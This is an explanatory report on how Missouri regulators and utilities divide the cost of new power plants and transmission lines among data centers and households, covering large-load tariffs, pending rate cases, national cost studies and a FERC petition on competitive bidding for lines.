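The rate base is the money the utility has invested but not yet recovered. The utility recovers that money a little each year through depreciation, and the return covers interest to lenders and profit to shareholders.

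Suppose a utility spends $100 million on substations and lines that last 40 years, and the PSC allows a 7% return. In the first year, customers pay $2.5 million for depreciation and $7 million for the return, plus taxes and maintenance. The return shrinks as they pay off the investment, and by year 21 it is $3.5 million. Over the 40 years, customers repay the $100 million and pay another $143.5 million for the return.

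The PSC then divides the revenue requirement among customer classes, such as households, small businesses and large industry. Analysts try to assign each cost to the classes that cause it, so they usually divide fuel costs by the energy each class uses, meter and billing costs by the number of customers, and much of the cost of plants and lines by each class's demand at the peak. No single method is correct for dividing the cost of a line that everyone uses. The choice of method matters for data centers because they run steadily, so their share of the year's energy is larger than their share of peak demand.

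Timing also affects who pays. In its November 2025 order on Evergy's large customers, the Missouri Public Service Commission said it sets prices using a utility's costs and revenues over a past period. If a data center opens after that period, its payments are extra revenue for the utility until the next rate case, but the utility also has to carry much of the cost of equipment it installs in the meantime.

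A fuel adjustment clause lets the utility pass on changes in fuel and wholesale power costs without waiting for the next rate case, and spreads them across its customers. When Evergy buys more power for a data center, the cost of that power goes through this clause, as do some of the charges Evergy pays to SPP.

### The separate route for regional lines

The owner of a regional line also recovers its costs plus a return, but under a formula that FERC approves. MISO or SPP collects the money from the utilities that use its network and passes it to the owner.

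The two grid operators divide the cost differently. MISO spreads the cost of its 2022 and 2024 portfolios across its northern and central states in proportion to the energy customers use. SPP generally divides the cost by voltage. It spreads the whole cost of lines of 300 kV and above across its region. For lines between 100 and 300 kV, it spreads a third of the cost across the region, and the area where the line stands pays the rest. In both regions, local customers pay for most smaller projects.

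A Missouri utility recovers these charges from its customers. The PSC can argue against a charge at FERC, but once FERC approves it, the PSC must let the utility recover it. The PSC still decides how to divide the charge between households and data centers.

Many of SPP's charges depend on each utility's share of the region's demand. When a data center opens in Kansas City, Evergy's share rises, so Evergy pays more and customers elsewhere in SPP pay slightly less. Evergy's other customers are protected only if the data center's payments cover the increase.

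### What the 2025 law requires

Governor Kehoe signed Senate Bill 4 in April 2025, and it took effect that August. It requires each investor-owned utility with more than 250,000 customers to have a separate tariff (a published set of prices and terms) for customers expected to reach a peak demand of 100 MW or more. For smaller investor-owned utilities, the threshold is 50 MW. The requirement doesn't cover cooperatives or city utilities.

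Under the law, the tariff should "reasonably ensure" that large customers pay a "representative share" of the cost of serving them. It should also keep "unjust or unreasonable" costs of serving them out of other customers' rates. KQ2's *Missouri leaders tout state's data center consumer protections* (2026) describes this as requiring large customers to pay their full share of grid and power costs, which is stronger than the law's wording. Lawmakers did not define a representative share or ban every increase that a data center might cause, leaving those judgments to the PSC.

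*SB 1750*, introduced in the Missouri Senate for the 2026 session, proposed lowering the 100 MW threshold to 50 MW. Both large utilities' tariffs already start at 75 MW, so the change would mainly affect customers between 50 and 75 MW. In October 2026, state and company officials were still citing Senate Bill 4 and the 75 MW tariffs as Missouri's main protections, KQ2 reported.

### What the law gave utilities

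Senate Bill 4 also helps utilities pay for new power plants. Missouri voters decided in 1976 that a utility could not charge customers for a plant until it was in service. The 2025 law makes an exception for new gas plants, letting the PSC add construction costs to the rate base while the plants are being built.

Suppose a utility spends $1 billion on a gas plant in equal amounts over four years. Its average investment during construction is $500 million, so at a 7% return customers would pay $35 million a year, or $140 million before the plant produces any power. The finished plant would then cost them less because they would have already paid the financing costs. If they hadn't, the utility would add those costs to the price of the plant, and customers would pay a return on them too.

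The drawback for today's customers is that they start paying before the data center does and take on more of the risk that the plant is late or the data center never opens. The PSC's staff wanted to use data centers' payments between rate cases to offset charges for unfinished plants. The PSC called this premature in the Evergy case, because no customer was yet paying such charges and Evergy had no customers on the new tariff.

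### The contracts for very large customers

The Missouri Public Service Commission (PSC) approved Evergy's plan on November 13, 2025, and Ameren's on November 24. Ameren's tariff took effect on January 4, 2026 (Ameren Missouri, 2025), and Evergy's on March 9 (PSC, *Order Approving Tariffs*, 2026). The third investor-owned utility, Empire District Electric, which trades as Liberty, still had a case in progress in April (PSC, *Utility Tariffs for Large Load Customers in Missouri*, 2026).

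| Term | Ameren Missouri | Evergy in Missouri |
|---|---|---|
| Who must use it | New customers expecting a peak of 75 MW or more, and expansions of that size | The same |
| Length of contract | 12 years, plus up to 5 years to build up to full demand | The same |
| Minimum payment | Demand charge on 80% of contracted capacity, plus small fixed charges | Demand charge on 80% of contracted capacity, plus a charge for substations and transmission |
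| Collateral | Two years of minimum bills, less up to 60% for strong credit | The same |
| Notice for leaving early | 24 months | 36 months |
| Exit fee | Minimum bills for the rest of the contract, up to 60 months; more during the build-up period | Minimum bills for the rest of the contract, and at least 12 months |
| Extra fee for short notice | Two minimum bills for each missing month | The same |
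| Connection | Customer pays | Customer pays |
| Upgrades to the shared transmission network | Not included in the connection cost | Not included in the connection cost |

Evergy's exit fee is stronger than Ameren's. A customer that left with ten years remaining would owe Evergy ten years of minimum bills but Ameren only five. The Missouri Public Service Commission's press release, *PSC Approves Ameren Missouri Large Load Power Rate Plan with Customer Protections* (2025), and KQ2 both give 36 months as the notice for ending service with Ameren. Under the tariff, that is the notice for not renewing a contract when it ends. A customer that gives this notice and stays until the contract ends pays no exit fee.

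Both contracts include a "cost stabilization rider", which affects data centers that qualify for Missouri's economic development discounts. If a discount takes a customer's bill below the standard large-customer rate, Ameren's rider adds the difference back. That stops other customers from paying for the discount, but doesn't show that the standard rate is high enough.

If Ameren can't serve a large customer from its existing system before its new plants open, its tariff allows it to buy capacity from other suppliers, and the customer pays the full cost under a separate agreement. To join the queue, anyone planning a load above 25 MW must normally put down a refundable $200,000 deposit toward the cost of planning. Ameren carries out advanced studies for only four projects at a time.

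### How much the minimum payment covers

The 80% minimum applies only to the demand charge, which depends on the customer's peak use rather than its total energy use. Ameren charges $22.43 per kilowatt a month in summer and $10.66 in the other eight months, or $175 per kilowatt a year. A 100 MW data center running at an 85% load factor would pay about $17.5 million a year in demand charges and $28.5 million for energy. The total is $46 million, or about 6.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, before fuel adjustments and other additions. Ameren Missouri has given investors the same figure.

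If the data center shut down but kept its contract, it would owe about $14 million a year, or 30% of its normal bill. That minimum can still be fair, because Ameren wouldn't have to supply the energy. But if the energy charge also helps pay for power plants and lines, other customers would lose that contribution.

The collateral would be about $28 million for the 100 MW customer and $280 million for a 1,000 MW customer. A company with a very strong credit rating and enough cash could cut the $280 million to $112 million. After the build-up period, the largest possible exit fee for the 100 MW customer would be about $70 million. Ameren would then try to sell the unused capacity and would refund the proceeds to the departing customer, up to the amount of the fee.

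A customer that stays can also cut its contracted capacity by 20% free of charge if it gives two years' notice. A 1,000 MW data center could therefore drop 200 MW even if Ameren had built plants to supply it.

### What the PSC left out

In Evergy's case, the PSC's staff opposed the settlement the company had reached with Google, other large customers, environmental groups and Ameren. The staff proposed a price structure with 25 elements and a cap on very large customers at 33% of each company's Missouri load. It also wanted exit fees to apply automatically if a customer's demand stayed below half the contracted amount for three months.

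The commissioners rejected these proposals. They found the price structure too complicated and likely to drive customers to other states, and they considered the 33% limit arbitrary. They also said that three months of low use does not prove that a customer is leaving. They gave considerable weight to economic development, which they described as one of the main purposes of Senate Bill 4.

The Office of the Public Counsel wanted a separate fuel adjustment clause for very large customers, so that the cost of buying power for them would not be passed on to households. The PSC answered that the law allows it to change the clause only in a general rate case. Until it does, those costs can still be passed on to households. The PSC also rejected Marke's proposal for a community benefits program, which he meant to offset what his office considered a subsidy to data centers.

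Ameren Missouri's *Non-Unanimous Global Stipulation and Agreement*, which the parties amended before the PSC approved it, adds a way to share extra revenue between rate cases. Each year, Ameren will compare what very large customers paid in base rates with the amount the PSC counted when it last set prices. If they paid more, customers may receive a share of the difference, depending on the company's return on equity. Ameren told investors that the customers' share is 65%.

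The money won't appear on bills immediately. According to the Missouri Public Service Commission's *Order Nunc Pro Tunc* (2025), the commission will decide in a later rate case how to return it, and will reserve amounts above a fixed percentage for low-income customers. Evergy has no equivalent in Missouri yet. The commissioners said they could consider one later, and noted that Evergy had used a similar mechanism in a Kansas rate case.

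The Public Counsel did not sign Ameren's settlement. The Consumers Council of Missouri, an advocacy group, asked the Missouri Public Service Commission to reconsider its approval of the settlement, and the commission refused in its *Order Denying Application for Rehearing* (2025).

The prices in Ameren's tariff are also provisional. The parties agreed on them to settle the case, and anyone may challenge them in the first rate case whose data include a customer of 75 MW or more. Ameren must then study the cost of serving such customers and propose how to divide it, so the most important decision about how data centers affect its household customers' bills is still to come.

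### The network upgrades that the tariffs leave out

Ameren's tariff requires a data center to pay for all the equipment that extends service to it, except transmission that MISO classifies as a network upgrade. Evergy's tariff makes the same exception for transmission that SPP classifies that way. For power lines, both tariffs require less than James O'Mara, Ameren's economic development manager, suggested when he told KQ2 that large customers "have to pay that cost", meaning the cost of serving them.

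A network upgrade strengthens the shared grid. In the earlier example of the town with two lines, the data center would pay for its own substation and the short line leading to it. The third line into town would probably count as a network upgrade, since everyone in town could use it. The line's owner would recover the cost through transmission charges, even though nobody would have needed the line without the data center.

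This exception exists because a new line usually benefits more than one customer, and its use changes over time. A data center that paid for the whole line could fairly object if a factory opened next door five years later and used it for free. But if the benefits to other customers are small, spreading the cost makes them pay for a line they didn't need.

Data centers still contribute to network upgrades through their regular rates. Evergy's minimum bill includes a specific charge for transmission, so a customer can't avoid it by using less power. But the tariffs don't assign the full cost of an upgrade to the customer that caused it.

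Federal rules could change that. In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked FERC to consider national rules for connecting customers larger than 20 MW to the transmission system. He proposed that these customers pay the full cost of the network upgrades their connections require. His proposal would cover the third line in the example, but not regional lines that planners justify on several grounds, because no single connection requires them. An earlier version of Ameren's settlement, Ameren Missouri's *Corrected Non-Unanimous Global Stipulation and Agreement*, allowed for a change of this kind by leaving the parties free to propose a new division of costs among Missouri customers if MISO changed its rules for large loads.

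SPP has tried to reduce the need for upgrades instead. In 2025 it asked its board and FERC to approve a faster connection process for large customers that accept temporary cuts in their supply. Those cuts could make some new lines unnecessary, so nobody would have to pay for them.

### Who pays for a $120 million line?

Suppose a regional line costs $120 million a year, and existing customers use 40 TWh a year. If only they pay for the line, the charge is $3.00 per MWh. If a data center then adds 8 TWh and everyone pays the same rate, the cost is spread over 48 TWh and the charge falls to $2.50 per MWh. Existing customers pay $100 million and the data center pays $20 million.

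| Situation | Charge per MWh | Existing customers pay per year | Compared with no data center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line needed anyway, no data center | $3.00 | $120 million | No change |
| Line needed anyway, data center opens | $2.50 | $100 million | $20 million less |
| Line built only for the data center | $2.50 | $100 million | $100 million more |
| Line built only for the data center, which then closes | $3.00 | $120 million | $120 million more, before any exit fee |

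The charge and the bills are the same in the second and third rows, but existing customers gain in one and lose heavily in the other. The outcomes differ because of what the utilities would have built without the data center, which does not appear on any bill. The PSC relied on the more favorable case when it found that data centers' steady use spreads fixed costs and lowers the average price. That finding holds for plants and lines that already exist or that other customers need anyway.

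Many real projects fall between these extremes. Suppose a smaller line costing $90 million a year would have been enough without the data center. Existing customers would then pay $10 million a year more with the data center, $100 million instead of $90 million. They break even if the data center raises the annual cost by exactly the $20 million it pays, and they gain if it raises the cost by less.

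The data center's share of the cost also depends on whether the cost is divided by energy use or peak demand. At an 85% load factor, the data center's 8 TWh means a peak of about 1,075 MW. If existing customers have a load factor of 55%, their peak is about 8,300 MW. The data center accounts for 17% of the energy but only 11% of the combined peak, assuming both peak at the same time. Dividing the cost by peak demand instead of energy use would reduce its payment from $20 million to about $14 million, and existing customers would pay the other $6 million.

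Spreading the cost across a region can leave the data center paying a much smaller share of the cost it causes. Suppose the 40 TWh is used by customers of one Missouri utility, in a region that uses 400 TWh. The data center raises the region's total to 408 TWh, and the charge is about 29 cents per MWh. The data center would pay $2.4 million a year, the Missouri utility's other customers $11.8 million, and customers elsewhere in the region about $106 million.

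This case is extreme because regional planners are supposed to share a line's cost only if it has wide benefits. It shows how little a data center may pay toward a line if the center's needs are one of several reasons to build it.

### What if the data center closes early?

If the line was needed anyway, existing customers lose their $20 million annual saving when the data center closes and pay $120 million a year, as they would have if it had never opened. If the utilities built the line only for the data center, existing customers pay the whole cost of a line they never needed.

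Missouri's exit fees would help if a data center left early. Under Ameren's tariff, a data center with a contract for 1,075 MW would have a minimum bill of about $150 million a year. If it left after the build-up period with at least five years remaining, it would owe about $750 million. That is more than the $600 million the line would cost over those five years, but the fee also has to cover the power plants and other equipment that Ameren had added for the customer, and the line could last for decades more.

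The fee also does not go directly to the people paying for the line. Ameren would hold it, with a return, until the next rate case, when the PSC would decide what to do with it. If the line belonged to another company or served several states, customers outside Ameren's territory might receive nothing.

Even if a data center completes its contract and leaves without a fee after 12 to 17 years, it can leave behind a power line with more than 20 years of payments remaining. Depreciation would have lowered the annual cost by then, and another customer might use the line. Ameren and Evergy might find a replacement quickly, since several gigawatts of data centers are under contract or in negotiation. They would have more trouble if AI companies cut back at the same time, which is also when an exit fee is most likely to be needed.

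### Were Jereza and Marke both right?

According to Schleis (2026), in *Missouri power grid faces costly upgrades as AI data centers drive electricity*, the voluntary pledge that Jereza cited is President Trump's ratepayer protection pledge. The pledge is a political commitment, and Jereza described it only in terms of generation. It doesn't set a price and can't change how MISO, SPP or the PSC divides costs. Even if every signer intends to pay for lines as well as power plants, a Missouri data center's bill will depend on its tariff and contract.

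Those contracts support much of what Jereza said. Large customers in Ameren's and Evergy's territories must pay for their own connections and sign long contracts, and most must provide substantial collateral. If they close before their contracts end, they owe money whether or not they signed the pledge. These requirements offer stronger protection than a pledge, and Missouri had adopted them before Jereza's visit.

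Marke said that transmission "largely gets glossed over". The tariffs support his point because they leave network upgrades out of what a data center pays for its connection. His warning about household bills depended on how regulators divide the cost. The PSC hasn't yet divided Ameren's costs in a rate case that includes a data center on the new tariff, and it doesn't control much of the cost of regional lines.

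Jereza's claim is therefore most reliable for a data center's own substation, and Marke's concern is strongest for a shared line that would not otherwise exist. Who pays for new power plants depends on whether the tariff's prices cover their cost and whether the customer stays long enough to pay for them. Neuman (2026) found in *AI data centers* that it is also hard to determine nationally how much households pay for this infrastructure and how much they benefit from it.

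## Do data centers raise other customers' bills?

Missouri's best evidence on this question comes from three requests for higher rates, none of which the PSC had decided by late November 2026.

| Utility | Date of request | Increase for a typical household | Reasons the company gives | When new rates would start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evergy Missouri Metro | February 6, 2026 | $17.70 a month | Grid investment, energy costs, operating expenses | By January 6, 2027 |
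| Ameren Missouri | June 26, 2026 | $13 a month | Storm hardening, grid upgrades, new generation | Mid-2027 |
| Evergy Missouri West | November 3, 2026 | $17.25 a month | New solar and gas plants, grid improvements, operating costs | After an 11-month review |

Evergy Missouri Metro is seeking an increase of $140.4 million a year, or 15.19%, from about 310,000 customers, according to Evergy's *Missouri Metro Rate Review*. KBSI's *Public hearings set for proposed Evergy Missouri Metro rate hike* gives $137.9 million for base rates. Evergy's total also includes a 0.3% increase for fuel, which would explain the difference. Ameren is seeking about $343 million a year, according to Shiner's *Ameren seeks electric rate increase* (2026). Missouri Business Alert's *Ameren Missouri customers’ bills could go up by $13 a month* (2026) puts that increase at roughly 10%.

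Utilities often get less than they ask for. In its previous case, Ameren requested $446 million a year, and the PSC allowed $355 million, starting in June 2025.

### What the companies blame

Neither Evergy Metro nor Ameren identifies data centers as the main cause of higher bills. Evergy has spent more than $500 million in the Metro area since its last base rate increase there in 2022. It replaced thousands of old wooden poles and underground cables, and installed equipment that isolates faults so that fewer customers lose power. In its filing letter, Evergy Missouri Metro also cites changes in energy costs and in operating and maintenance expenses. Evergy says its rate request includes no data center costs.

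Ameren Missouri's *Storm hardening, electric grid upgrades and new generation underpin request* (2026) describes improvements that are already in service. Amazon's and Google's data centers in Ameren's territory are still in development, so it is hard to attribute much of the requested increase to them. However, a utility can build ahead of demand. Schleis reported that consumer advocates responded to the request by asking that data centers pay their fair share.

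Missouri West's case is different because much of the new money is for power plants. The company wants to recover the cost of two solar farms totaling 172 MW, due to open in spring 2027, and of gas plants that would add 1,065 MW in 2029, 2030 and 2032 (Higham and Gibbs, 2026, *Missouri’s second-biggest energy company wants to raise bills*).

Utilities with no large data centers are raising prices too. The day before Missouri West's filing, Minnesota Power asked to raise household bills by about $24 a month. It said the request was unrelated to a data center planned for Hermantown.

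In October, *Why do energy bills in Kansas and Missouri keep rising?* (Wheaton, 2026) attributed rising rates to data center demand, severe weather and the aging grid. The headline gave the most weight to the grid. In the version that the Lawrence Journal-World reprinted, Charles Hua, who runs the consumer education group PowerLines, also emphasized the grid, saying that old equipment is more vulnerable to storms and that repairs are expensive. PowerLines estimated that utilities nationwide had requested $18.6 billion in rate increases so far in 2026, including about $3 billion in the Midwest.

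Part of the Metro increase is also delayed from earlier years. Evergy says its residential rates there fell by 1% between 2017 and 2025 while prices rose about 29%, which is a drop of more than a fifth after inflation. Even with the full 15.19% increase, Metro's rates would still be lower in real terms than in 2017. Evergy is using these figures to support its own request, but they are consistent with how regulation works. Four years of spending reached customers in a single case, so the size of the increase is weak evidence of what changed in 2026.

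### Bills, rates and household budgets

A household's bill can rise even when its rate doesn't, because the household uses more electricity. Kansas City had its fourth-warmest fall on record in 2026, and people ran their air conditioners later into the year. Neumann (2026) reports in *Kansas City had its 4th-warmest fall ever* that electricity use was up more than 30% in three years. That figure probably describes the fall months, since annual use doesn't grow nearly that fast. A family that used 30% more electricity at the same price would pay roughly 30% more, and might blame a data center if it compared only its bills.

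The rate requests come on top of this. Missouri West's request is $17.25 a month for a household using 1,005 kilowatt-hours, or about 1.7 cents per kilowatt-hour, so a household that uses more in a hot month would pay more.

Many families have little room in their budgets for higher bills. KSMU's *Midwest utilities want less competition to build the grid faster* describes a letter in which state senator Tracy McCreery says that nearly a quarter of Missourians spend 6% or more of their household income on utility bills, which she calls an unaffordable energy burden. For a household earning $30,000 a year, 6% is $150 a month. Missouri West's increase would take another 0.7% of that household's income, but only 0.2% of a $100,000 income. Nonprofits in Kansas City told Neumann that they already lacked the resources to meet the need for help.

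McCreery attributes her constituents' rising bills mainly to the cost of transmission and distribution. That is consistent with Evergy Metro's account, but less so with Missouri West's, because power plants make up a large part of Missouri West's request.

### What data centers have paid so far

Both Evergy companies say data centers made their requests smaller. Evergy reduced the Metro request by $25 million because it expected revenue from large data centers operating in 2026. Without that reduction, it would have asked for about $165 million. If households get the same share of the reduction as of the increase, it saves a typical household about $3 a month.

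The credit in Missouri West is larger. Evergy expects revenue from two data centers to reduce its request there by $61 million a year. Spread evenly over the company's 340,000 customers, this would be about $15 a month each. Households would get less because shops and factories also share the reduction.

These credits are for revenue, but the effect on other customers depends on revenue minus the cost of serving the data centers. In the Metro case, the two amounts may be close for now if Evergy is right that it included no data center costs. Some costs can still reach households through the fuel adjustment clause, which covers the power Evergy buys for data centers.

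Under the Missouri West request that credits the $61 million a year, customers would also start paying for gas plants more than four years before the last one opens. Existing customers keep the whole credit if Missouri West needs all of this gas capacity to serve them. But if it is building more than about $870 million worth because of the data centers, a 7% annual return on that unfinished investment would use up the credit, even before taxes and depreciation.

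Deciding between these cases requires a forecast of what Missouri West would build without the two data centers. The PSC's staff and the Office of the Public Counsel have 11 months to press for such a forecast. In 2025, the PSC declined to use data centers' payments to offset charges for unfinished plants, partly because no customer was yet paying such charges. That reason will no longer apply if the PSC approves this request.

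Evergy also proposes to return to customers 65% of any Missouri West earnings above the level regulators allow. Households would get part of the gain if data centers grew faster than expected between rate cases, unless the company's own costs absorbed the extra revenue.

The Metro case may be the first to resolve some of these questions, but the public may not see how. The Missouri Public Service Commission's *Docket Sheet* lists a partial settlement, marked "highly confidential", on Evergy's service for very large customers. The parties finished their main briefs on November 18, and the commission's *Calendar Display* lists January 6 as the deadline for a decision.

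### How average rates can fall while households pay more

Campbell, Evergy's chief executive, argues that revenue from data centers puts "downward pressure on rates for all other customers". National research offers some support, but most of it measures average rates, which can fall while a household's rate rises.

A utility's average rate is its total cost, C, divided by its sales, S. If a new customer adds ΔC to the cost and ΔS to the sales, the average rate falls whenever

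ΔC / ΔS < C / S

In other words, each new megawatt-hour has to cost less to supply than the existing ones do on average. For the other customers to gain, the new customer has to pay more than it adds to the cost. If it pays a price P,

ΔC < P × ΔS

The second condition is usually harder to meet. Large customers pay less per kilowatt-hour than households because they take power at high voltage and use it steadily.

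Suppose a utility sells 40 TWh a year at an average of 11 cents per kilowatt-hour and collects $4.4 billion. Data centers then add 10 TWh, which costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour to supply, or $800 million. The total cost is now $5.2 billion for 50 TWh, and the average rate falls to 10.4 cents. But if the data centers pay only 6.2 cents, about what Ameren's tariff comes to before fuel adjustments, they contribute $620 million. Other customers pay the remaining $4.58 billion, and their average rate rises to 11.45 cents. A household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month would pay $4.50 more each month, even though the utility's overall average rate had fallen.

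The 8 cents is an assumption. If the utility could serve the data centers for 5 cents from plants and lines it already had, the other customers' rate would fall to 10.7 cents.

### Evidence that growth lowers rates

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which the Department of Energy funds, and the Brattle Group published the best-known work on this side of the debate in 2025. They compared states between 2019 and 2024 and found that average retail prices tended to rise less, or to fall after inflation, where electricity use grew most. Their explanation is that much of a utility's cost is fixed in the short run, so higher sales spread that cost over more kilowatt-hours.

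They also found that retail electricity prices nationwide have risen by more than 30% since 2019, roughly in line with inflation, and that real prices have fallen in a majority of states. The steepest increases were in California and on the East Coast, where damage to infrastructure was a large part of the cause, according to the Lawrence Journal-World reprint.

A comparison of states cannot show that the growth caused the lower prices. Data center developers look for cheap power, so low prices may have attracted some of the growth. The comparison also covers all kinds of growth, during a period when many utilities still had spare capacity. Ryan Hledik of Brattle, one of the researchers, says in the Lawrence Journal-World reprint that there is no reason to panic, but he urges action now because decisions about supply will eventually affect costs as demand grows.

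In a study commissioned by Amazon, the consulting firm Energy and Environmental Economics (E3) compared what Amazon's data centers pay several utilities with what it costs to serve them. E3 estimated in 2025 that a typical 100 MW site would bring in about $3.4 million a year more than it costs to serve. This is the right comparison for other customers because it tests the second condition above. But Amazon paid for the study, and the surplus is small. It comes to about $4 per MWh if the site runs most of the time, so a modest underestimate of the cost of new power plants would erase it.

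A third study, S&P Global Energy's *Powering Growth and Affordability* (2026), found that selected new transmission lines in the eastern half of the country would return $1.42 to $1.77 in benefits for each dollar of cost and would lower retail rates. If demand grows faster, the return rises to between $1.62 and $1.89. National Grid, which owns transmission lines, and the Electricity Customer Alliance supported the study.

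S&P's analysts compared a future with the new lines to one without them, with the data centers in both. They picked lines that would be heavily used and relieve severe congestion, and assumed that all of them would open by 2035 and never fail. The results therefore support building good lines for demand that is coming anyway. They aren't evidence that data centers lower bills, because they don't show whether a household would be better off without that demand.

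### Evidence that costs shift to households

The largest cost estimates come from PJM, the mid-Atlantic grid operator. PJM holds capacity auctions, which pay power plants to be available when demand is high. In the auction for the year that began in June 2025, the price rose from about $29 to $270 per MW per day, and the total cost reached $14.7 billion. Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, recalculated the result without data centers and attributed $9.3 billion of the total to them.

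The increase was so large because every plant in the auction receives the same price. When data centers made capacity scarce, customers paid more for old plants as well as new ones, although the old plants cost no more to run than before. Data centers paid some of the $9.3 billion, since they buy capacity too, but households and other businesses paid much of it.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, reviewed local transmission projects in seven PJM states and found that utilities had passed on more than $4 billion in costs for connecting data centers in 2024 to their customers as a whole. That figure is the cost of building the projects, which customers will repay over decades. Data centers will cover part of it through their own transmission charges, so the amount shifted to other customers is less than $4 billion.

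Virginia's legislative audit commission found in *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024) that data centers there were paying the full cost of their service at the time. But it also projected that by 2040, growth in demand could add $14 to $37 a month, before inflation, to what a typical Dominion household pays for generation and transmission.

E3, which found a small surplus from Amazon's data centers, also did the modeling for Virginia that found a large future cost for the state's households. The two findings are consistent because a data center can pay its share under today's rates and still be part of growth that raises everyone's rates.

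### Which findings apply to Missouri?

PJM's auction results mostly don't apply to Missouri. Many utilities in PJM own no power plants and have to buy capacity for their customers at the auction price. Ameren and Evergy own most of their plants, and the Missouri Public Service Commission (PSC) sets their rates based on what those plants cost. A higher market price for capacity affects Ameren's customers only to the extent that the company has to buy more capacity than it sells. Evergy's grid operator, SPP, holds no capacity auction.

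Ameren expects to buy some capacity. Covering its entire projected winter shortfall of 1,669 MW in 2030 at PJM's price of $270 per megawatt-day would cost about $41 million for a three-month season, or about an eighth of the rate increase it is requesting now. Its large-load tariff can assign the cost of such purchases to the data centers that make them necessary.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' finding applies to Missouri in principle, because the state's tariffs also don't include shared network upgrades in what a data center pays for its connection. The dollar figure can't be applied to Missouri, because it reflects how many data centers PJM's utilities were connecting.

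S&P's study covers only part of Missouri. It includes SPP and treats Kansas City as a main center of data center growth, but it leaves out MISO's northern region, where Ameren operates.

The Lawrence Berkeley and Brattle finding is a good guide to the first few years. Missourians bought about a tenth less electricity in 2024 than in 2010, so the cost of the poles, wires and plants is spread over fewer sales. A data center that can use existing equipment adds sales to help cover that cost. Evergy's $25 million credit in the Metro case is an example.

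That opportunity is limited because both companies need new plants for the large customers they have already signed. Evergy is also in advanced discussions for another 1 to 2 GW of large loads (DiGangi, 2026, *Evergy has 3 GW of large loads signed*).

Virginia is the closest comparison for Missouri's future. Dominion owns power plants and recovers their cost through regulated rates, much as Ameren and Evergy do. Data centers used about a quarter of Virginia's electricity in 2023. If Missouri's data centers eventually draw all the power they have contracted for, they will use 21% to 33% of the state's electricity, assuming other demand stays at its 2024 level. Virginia's figure of $14 to $37 a month is still not a forecast for Missouri, where fuel, land and construction costs differ and where exit fees and minimum payments now give other customers some protection.

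The problem is the same in both states. Ameren's older plants are partly paid off, and new ones cost much more per megawatt. If a data center pays an average share of the cost of all plants, old and new, it pays less than the cost of the new plant it requires. The average then rises, and households pay the difference. To prevent this, the PSC would have to assign more of the cost of new plants to the customers that made them necessary.

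## Would competitive bidding make new lines cheaper?

Besides dividing the cost of a new line, regulators can try to lower that cost by making developers compete to build the line. In April 2026, nine utilities filing as the Grid Acceleration Coalition (2026) asked FERC to stop requiring competitive bidding for many large lines in MISO and SPP. The nine included all three of Missouri's investor-owned electric utilities (Ameren, Evergy and Empire District Electric). The coalition argues that bidding delays lines that data centers need. Opponents expect customers to pay more without bidding.

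### Who may build a line

Until 2011, the utility already serving an area, known as the incumbent, generally had a right of first refusal, which let it build planned regional lines there before other developers could bid. FERC's Order 1000 removed that federal right for many regional projects. Federal appeals courts upheld the change for both MISO and SPP in 2016, according to Harvard ELI (2026), a filing in the current case by Harvard Law School's Electricity Law Initiative.

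Order 1000 left state laws in place, so utilities turned to the legislatures. Minnesota, Iowa and Texas passed their own rights of first refusal. Iowa's Supreme Court overturned the Iowa law and a federal court ruled against the Texas law, according to E&E News' *Utilities ask FERC to halt transmission competition across Midwest, Plains*. The US Justice Department later warned Iowa that a new law could raise prices. In 2023 Evergy sought such a law in Kansas, and the governor of Illinois vetoed one that would have helped Ameren.

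Missouri has no such law, which is why MISO could invite bids for new lines in the north of the state. Paul Cicio chairs the Electricity Transmission Competition Coalition (ETCC), a group of large energy users and consumer advocates. He says the utilities went to FERC because they couldn't get state legislation, according to *Missouri lawmakers fight utility bid to bypass competition on new power lines* (Schleis, 2026). Davis Strobridge of ITC, a transmission company that signed the petition, gave Schleis a different reason. He said the country had time to experiment in 2011, when demand was barely growing.

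### What the utilities want from FERC

The utilities want FERC to rule that the bidding requirements in MISO and SPP are "unjust and unreasonable", the legal test for changing them. They propose two remedies. The first would exempt any regional line from bidding if it is needed to connect new customers or power plants and bidding would delay their service. The second would have both grid operators suspend bidding for five years.

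Either remedy would apply only to lines that MISO and SPP had not yet put out to bid. The petition therefore wouldn't affect the northern Missouri lines that Ameren already has the right to build. It could affect much of SPP's new transmission plan, which costs $22.8 billion (Walton, 2026, *SPP expands with new Colorado member, $22.8B transmission plan*). That is about three times the cost of SPP's 2024 plan.

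MISO takes no position on whether competition is good policy, but it sees problems with both remedies. In its *Answer of the Midcontinent Independent System Operator, Inc* (2026), MISO told FERC that the first remedy, an exemption, could cover nearly every long-range line, because almost all of them would serve some expected plant or customer. A utility could also avoid competition by submitting a speculative request for new load, and disputes over exemptions could use up the time saved. A suspension would be easier to run, but FERC would have to say exactly when bidding would resume. MISO did not address the claims about SPP.

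Neil Chatterjee, a former FERC chairman, told Utility Dive that the commission should reform the bidding process rather than suspend it. According to T&D World's *Grid Acceleration Coalition Urges FERC to Speed Changes to Transmission Solicitation Rules*, the utilities say support for changing the rules is growing, including among the large technology companies that build data centers. Opponents include state consumer advocates, among them Delaware's. In comments published by the Maryland Office of People's Counsel, the advocates asked FERC not to weaken Order 1000.

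The utilities had asked for a decision by July 16, but FERC's *Pending Complaints* still listed the case in November. In August, FERC rejected calls to require bidding for a different group of projects, according to *FERC approves MISO cost recovery plan for transmission projects built in PJM* (Howland, 2026). That case concerned Exelon and Duke Energy utilities, so it is a poor guide to what the commission will decide here.

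### The case for competition

Utilities earn a return on what they invest, so a more expensive line usually brings them more profit, unless regulators refuse to let them recover wasteful spending. A developer that has to compete for the project has a reason to offer a low price, and often to cap the costs it may charge customers.

Geoff Marke of the Office of the Public Counsel told Schleis that bidding would "force everybody to be more professional and curb those costs". Two Missouri legislators also wrote to FERC against the petition. State senator Tracy McCreery, a Democrat from Kirkwood, fears that utilities with a right of first refusal would have "no regard for cost", and Representative Ben Keathley, a Republican from Chesterfield, raised similar concerns.

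Marke's argument applies even if an outside company doesn't win the bidding. Ameren had to compete for its $273 million contract to build part of the line between Denny and Maywood in northern Missouri. The whole project's estimated cost has fallen since 2022, which is encouraging, but nobody will know the final cost until the line is finished.

A line may end up costing more than the winning bid. In the same project, the PSC later ordered more expensive shared towers for part of the line. Whether the developer or customers pay for a change like that depends on the exceptions in the developer's contract.

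### Do low bids lead to low final costs?

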